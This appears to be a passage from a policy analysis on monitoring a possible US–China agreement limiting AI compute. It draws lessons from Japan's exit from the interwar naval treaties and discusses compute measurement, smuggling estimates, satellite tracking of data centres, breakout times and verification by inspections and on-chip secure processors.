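| 1. Better terms | 70 per cent of American strength instead of 60 (1929–30) | A higher cap, or an exemption for medical research |
| 2. Doubts about the method | Hirota questions limitation by ratio (January 1934) | Computing power is the wrong thing to limit |
| 3. Equality as a right | One tonnage ceiling for every navy (October 1934) | Both countries must be allowed the same total number of chips |
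| 4. Refusal on any terms | Hirota in private: Japan must end the treaties whatever the powers concede (September 1934) | No foreign government may limit our AI |

Japan reached the fourth step in private before it announced the third in public, so an outsider should not wait for the last step. The third step depends on what the agreement limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same ceiling on a training run for every country, which gives China formal equality, so a claim to parity would have to concern something else, such as the total number of chips.

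The second step has a more innocent explanation in AI than it had for warships. Better software steadily weakens a cap on computing power, so an official who supported the agreement could sincerely say that it limited the wrong thing. The test is whether the official proposes a replacement limit. It would be a warning if a president, responsible minister or chief negotiator moved from the first step to a later one, offered no replacement, and repeated the position at the next formal meeting. Most threats to leave international organisations come to nothing, so even this would justify asking questions but not predicting that the country will leave.

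The scale only works from the day of signing. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at a summit in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That statement is close to the fourth step, yet he agreed to an alert system for AI incidents at the same summit.

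Software can now do some of the coding. *MDAF* (2026) describes an automated system that labels governments' policies towards China by subject, attitude, motive and the level of the official involved. The researchers applied it to British policy from 2010 to 2024, and to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2017 to 2024. In the American data, ministers accounted for 38.3 per cent of the policy events. The speaker's level matters because a foreign minister's doubts about a treaty mean more than a general's. The study covers policy towards China as a whole rather than an AI race, so an analyst would have to add a category for rejecting limits on AI.

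Such a system needs checking against human readers, and its overall accuracy can be misleading because outright rejections are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 statements reject limits and a program labels 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the rejections but also flag about 50 other statements, so only about one flagged statement in six would actually reject limits.

Human coders can seem more reliable than they are for the same reason. If two readers each mark a tenth of the statements as rejections, they will agree on 82 per cent of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 90 per cent, they are only 44 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement (0.08 ÷ 0.18). Responsible officials make so few statements about an agreement that several people can read each one the program flags.

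Counting keywords would be a worse measure. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A count of the phrase "AI race" in American documents would fall after that date even if policy stayed the same. The drop would be uneven, because some agencies still used "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An analyst could search for both terms, but should still treat the order as a break in the data.

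Much of the talk of a race is also aimed at domestic audiences. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI companies use the supposed race with China to resist regulation. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. A rise in such talk might mean only that Congress is debating a bill.

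Sources disagree about whether Chinese officials talk the same way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that the stronger forms of the race story come almost entirely from the West, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that the arms-race framing is used against regulation in both countries. If the first view is right, the absence of race language in Chinese texts is normal and does not show that China is committed to limits. Either way, monitors should compare each government's language with its own earlier statements rather than with the other government's.

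Bessent's speech of 10 November is a good test for any coding scheme. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and that their interests would not always coincide. But he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A program that scored tone might well mark the speech as hostile. The speech would not register on the scale above, because Bessent did not reject any limit and was defending the talks.

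Governments that know foreigners are scoring their statements can adjust what they say. False reassurance is the more likely deception, since a government that plans to leave gains time if others expect it to stay. In September 1934 Hirota sent reassurances to the American and British ambassadors just after his cabinet had decided to end the treaty. Reassurances should therefore count for little unless the government also does something it would avoid if it planned to leave, such as admitting inspectors. An official's rejection of limits is harder to dismiss when that official needs the talks to succeed. Chinese officials repeat set phrases, so the disappearance of one, such as Xi's call to keep AI under human control, might be easier to notice than a change of tone.

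### Violence

As of early December 2026, there was no known attack or threat in either country over an AI agreement. Several Americans connected with AI had faced violence or threats for other reasons. On 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police found a document that called for killing AI executives and investors, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report. A Texas man pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. The same month, someone who had applied for a job at the company under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children over a supposed theft.

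These attackers, as far as their motives are known, were angry at AI or at the companies that build it. In Japan the danger came from people who hated limits, and the victims included the prime minister who had accepted them. By contrast, someone who wants AI stopped is more likely to welcome an agreement than to attack its negotiators, and the American threats might even push companies towards accepting limits. An analyst who only counted AI-related violence would take it as a sign that an agreement was in danger, even though the attackers might have supported that agreement.

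Another error would be to count threats unrelated to the agreement. Treasury Secretary Bessent, the chief American negotiator on AI, moved from his home to a military base because of Iranian threats, according to a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. Iran had no part in the talks. An incident should therefore count only if the target worked on the agreement and the attacker gave that work as a reason.

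American sources are fairly good, but while police can report an attack within hours, evidence about its motive comes out over months. At a hearing in July, three months after the attack on Altman's home, a judge was still setting the date of the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the suspect's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Companies may also keep threats private. Reviews of anti-AI violence, such as McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), can fill some gaps but appear irregularly. In China the state controls both the press and the courts, so a count of zero attacks there would be very weak evidence that none had happened.

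One attack, even one that met both conditions, would not be enough for a warning. In Japan the navy's leniency towards Inukai's killers was a better signal than the killing. For an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a minister or general who excused an attack on a negotiator, or a court that let the defendants campaign against the agreement and then gave them light sentences. A second warning would be if supporters stopped defending the agreement in public after threats. Monitors can check this by counting how many people on the personnel list still defend it under their own names, although some may have stopped because they left office or changed their minds.

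## Measuring a build-up under an AI agreement

Naval staffs in the 1930s could compare fleets because the treaties measured every warship in tons. An agreement to limit AI would need its own unit, and compute is the best candidate. Counting chips and data centres takes less guesswork than interpreting a dismissal or a speech. Still, estimates of China's share of the world's AI hardware range from about 5 to 18 per cent, mostly because analysts count different things.

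### A unit to replace the ton

Many analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how that nonprofit research institute tracks data centres, defines one as the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip on 8-bit numbers, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second for each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

An agreement would have to specify the number format used to measure computing capacity, because an H100 chip is only about half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). That is about 5 million H100-equivalents if the ministry means 8-bit operations, and about 10 million if it means 16-bit ones.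 The Washington treaty avoided a similar ambiguity by specifying that a ship's weight be measured without fuel.

Peak arithmetic also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which affect how many AI agents a data centre can run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when measured with memory and links included, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A government could therefore run many more agents by replacing old chips with newer ones, while keeping the same number of H100-equivalents.

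China's share of the world's AI compute depends heavily on how it is measured. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share at about 11 per cent when measured by the power the chips use. Customs records suggest that China has acquired about 10 per cent of the compute added since 2022 and the United States 72 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of all AI chips by number, but many were weaker models. Negotiators who based a ratio on existing shares could more than triple China's allowance by choosing the highest of these figures instead of the lowest.

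### How outsiders obtain the figures

The ownership estimates begin with the revenue of chip makers such as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains how the institute converts this revenue into an estimated number of chips and divides them among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Chip makers record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

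Smuggling is the largest gap in the Chinese figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. One extrapolates from indictments and press reports about diverted chips, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each sells. The same report implies that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. China's total was therefore probably between 1.5 and 2.8 million, and an outsider could not have told whether it exceeded a cap of 2 million.

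Customs records show some of what company filings miss. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, so analysts can follow them from there. They can also compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch is suspicious, but it doesn't show how many chips the servers held. Chips that China both makes and uses never cross a border, so analysts have to estimate those separately.

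Satellite images show many of the buildings where the chips end up. AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works out how much power the computers inside can use. It then infers the type of chip from what the owner has probably bought, and checks the result against building permits and company statements. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause large errors. Epoch AI once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

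The largest known American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The Huawei site has 14 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 5.5 per cent of its compute, because its chips do less work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that an Alibaba site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

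The Horinger images also show how an outsider can date a build-up. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with more than four times the compute of the first. Analysts took details such as turning fans and parked cars as signs that a building was in use. But Chinese data are sparser than American data, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese compute figures as lower bounds.

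Chip production is a better guide to how fast China could add computing power without imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate, with Huawei making the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and the United States 6.89 million. The American total presumably includes chips that American companies design and have made in Taiwan. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* puts Huawei's expected capacity for the year at 750,000 of its own chips. That matches the top of the Hudson range if one B300 equals about five Huawei chips, and the bottom if it equals about twelve.

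Spending is easier to find but harder to convert into compute. The five largest owners of American data centres will spend about $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*. Hart reports that China plans to invest $532 billion over five years, or about $106 billion a year. These figures are hard to compare because the first is a projection of company spending, the second is a government plan, and a dollar buys less compute in China. If every site cost $38 billion per gigawatt, as Epoch AI assumes, Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about $32,000. Announced projects are a worse guide than money spent. American developers have announced or planned 509 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but IEEE ComSoc describes a forecast that assumes only 183 gigawatts will be finished by the end of 2032.

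Tests of AI models come closest to measuring what governments care about. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points on a public leaderboard, according to *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford University's AI Index. The lead had been at least 17.5 points in early 2023. Leaderboard points don't show how long the trailing country would need to catch up, so Finke's estimate of about seven months is more useful here.

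China's best models are in some ways easier for outsiders to test. The Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT (2026) reported in August that four of the five best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Chinese. But a developer in either country can keep its strongest model for its own staff, so public scores are a lower bound on the capability of a country's best models.

### Actual and permitted compute

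The comparison of actual with permitted tonnage works for compute too, with one addition for projects already under way:

committed share = (installed compute + compute under construction − compute due for retirement) ÷ permitted compute

Suppose an agreement lets each of two states have 20 million H100-equivalents.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 18 million | 6 million |
| Share of the cap already filled | 90% | 30% |
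| Under construction | 6 million | 8 million |
| Due for retirement | 1 million | 1 million |
| Total when finished | 23 million | 13 million |
| Committed share of the cap | 115% | 65% |

State A's construction would take it 3 million H100-equivalents over the limit, so it would have to cancel that much, negotiate a higher cap or leave. State B could finish everything it has started and still be well inside the limit. An observer who compared growth rates would suspect B instead, because B is more than doubling its compute while A is adding just over a quarter. A also loses more by staying, since it now has three times as much compute as B and the two would be equal if both filled their allowances. Japan was in A's position at the end of 1933, when it had almost reached its London limit and the United States had plenty of room to build.

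Under an equal cap, the United States would probably be State A, because it has acquired about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. A cap that preserved today's proportions would remove that problem but give China the same grievance Japan had, that the treaty kept it in an inferior position.

The drafts by Finke and by Scher and colleagues limit the size of a single training run instead of a country's total compute, so a state could own any number of chips and still comply. Under such an agreement, a committed share above 100 per cent has no meaning, and installed compute shows only how quickly a state could break the limit.

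### Breakout time and notice periods

Breakout time is how long a state would need to gain a significant advantage by abandoning a limit. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. For AI, the state would need chips, a powered building to put them in, and time to train and deploy a model.

According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site is expected to take twelve. The four-month case is probably xAI's first Colossus. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports xAI's claim that it built the site in 122 days. The company put it in a former Electrolux factory, so satellite images would not have shown a new building going up. Most large sites take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build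 massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. At Horinger, a building has taken about two years from the start of work on its shell to near-full operation.

The table compares these times with three notice periods: Finke's four months, the twelve months in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the Washington treaty's twenty-four. It assumes that the departing state already has access to chips, starts work on the day it gives notice, and may legally build, but may not train a forbidden model, until the limits end.

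| Source of the compute | Months to prepare | Months still needed after 4 months' notice | After 12 months' notice | After 24 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres it already has | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new site at the fastest speed so far | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The fastest planned gigawatt site | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A slow gigawatt site | 43 | 39 | 31 | 19 |

A longer notice period gives the other members more time to respond. It also lets the departing state finish more of its preparations before the limits end, unless the agreement restricts construction as well as training.

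Finke's four months is meant for a different danger, that a country outside the agreement is racing to catch up. If the outsider built a site at record speed, members bound by twelve months' notice would have to wait eight months after it opened, or twenty months if the notice period were twenty-four. Short notice is therefore better for members who mainly fear an outsider, and long notice for those who mainly fear each other, provided that inspections continue until the last day.

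### Breakout with existing data centres

The first row of the table is the most worrying. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100-equivalent, a run on Horinger would pass that limit in under nine hours, and a run on Colossus 2 would pass it in about 28 minutes. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 36 days on Horinger and about two days on Colossus 2.

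Real runs would be slower, particularly at Horinger, where two kinds of chip are spread over several buildings. A finished run also gives no advantage until the developer has refined, tested and deployed the model. But the state would not need to build or buy anything, and satellite images would show the same fans turning as before.

Much of the existing compute could be redirected in this way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that others besides the leading developers use a great deal of it. Suppose a country uses a tenth of its chips for training and the rest to run existing models for customers. If it moved them all to training, it would have ten times as much training compute almost at once. The customers would lose their service, and their complaints might reach outsiders before any other evidence did.

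### Ordinary growth and hidden capacity

A sudden build-up would stand out less under an AI agreement than it did under the naval treaties, because commercial AI has no equivalent of the quiet years in naval building. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months. If that pace continued, the largest site would be about 1.5 times its original size at the end of a four-month notice period, 3.3 times after twelve months and nearly 11 times after twenty-four, even if nobody was preparing to leave.

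An alarm based on growth alone would therefore go off constantly. A mismatch would be better evidence, such as a building with far more power and cooling than its declared chips need. This would most closely resemble the Japanese light cruisers designed with room for heavier guns. Such a mismatch would still not prove an intention to leave the agreement, since companies also build ahead of demand.

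Outsiders also miss many sites. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Sites under 100 megawatts are the easiest to overlook, yet a 100-megawatt site with chips as efficient as Colossus 2's would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents and could pass the draft's training limit in about six hours. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, though newer chips produce so much heat that this design may not last. Observation can be patchy even at known sites. The published timeline for Horinger has no entry between June 2025 and March 2026, though a government with its own satellites could look more often.

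Even a complete map would not show who uses the chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. American export rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips located outside China. If a Chinese company trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia, a count by territory would assign the compute to Malaysia, and a count by ownership would assign it to the cloud company.

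Efficiency gains are even harder to detect, because installed compute, spending and electricity use can all stay flat while a state's models improve. Tests might reveal the improvement, but only if examiners could use the models.

### Which checks would give early warning

Scher and colleagues would use supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections on demand to find existing chips. The chips would then go to monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The inspectors would mainly check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Secure devices on the chips might later take over part of this work.

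*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design for such a device. Each AI chip would carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could confirm how the chip had been used and, in some versions, block forbidden work. If two blocs did not trust each other's designs, each could supply one of a pair of processors, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed.

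They would also have inspectors watch the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres. Testers would examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with n devices and testers sampled a share p of all devices, the chance of the sample including at least one altered device would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in a thousand, that is 63 per cent for a batch of 1,000 altered devices but only 10 per cent for a batch of 100. Sampling therefore has a good chance of exposing a secret training project, which would need many altered chips, but is unlikely to expose the theft of a finished model, which might need only one.

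These methods would give very different amounts of warning.

| Check | What it could reveal | When |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for memory, chip packaging and new chip factories | Plans for more chips than the agreement allows | Months or years before a breach |
| Satellite images and building permits | New or enlarged data centres | A year or more before use for most large sites; about five months if the first sign is a finished roof |
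| Chip register and factory inspections | Chips missing from monitored sites | Before a breach, if inspectors count often enough |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret sites or a decision to leave | Unpredictable, but possibly first |
| Inspectors or secure processors at data centres | A switch from running models to training them, or tampering | As a breach begins |
| Tests of released models | A model too capable for the legal limit | After a breach |

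The earliest physical warning would come from the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that new chip factories take several years to build, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database that tracks how much memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. Memory is probably the more useful of the two to track in China, because a shortage of it limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. If China suddenly stockpiled memory, monitors might see it before the chips were made, but the stockpile would show only that China wanted more chips, which is already true.

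Secure processors would give the clearest evidence, but it would come late. If a state disabled them or expelled the inspectors, the other members would know almost at once that something was wrong. If the state already had enough chips installed, however, it could exceed the training limit within hours.

That would change if the processors could also switch chips off. Finke describes proposals under which members would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could shut it down by withholding the keys, though his own recommendations assume that no such system exists. Under such a system, a departing state would first have to break into its chips or replace them. If breaking in proved too difficult, its breakout time would again depend on factories and construction sites, which outsiders are more likely to see.
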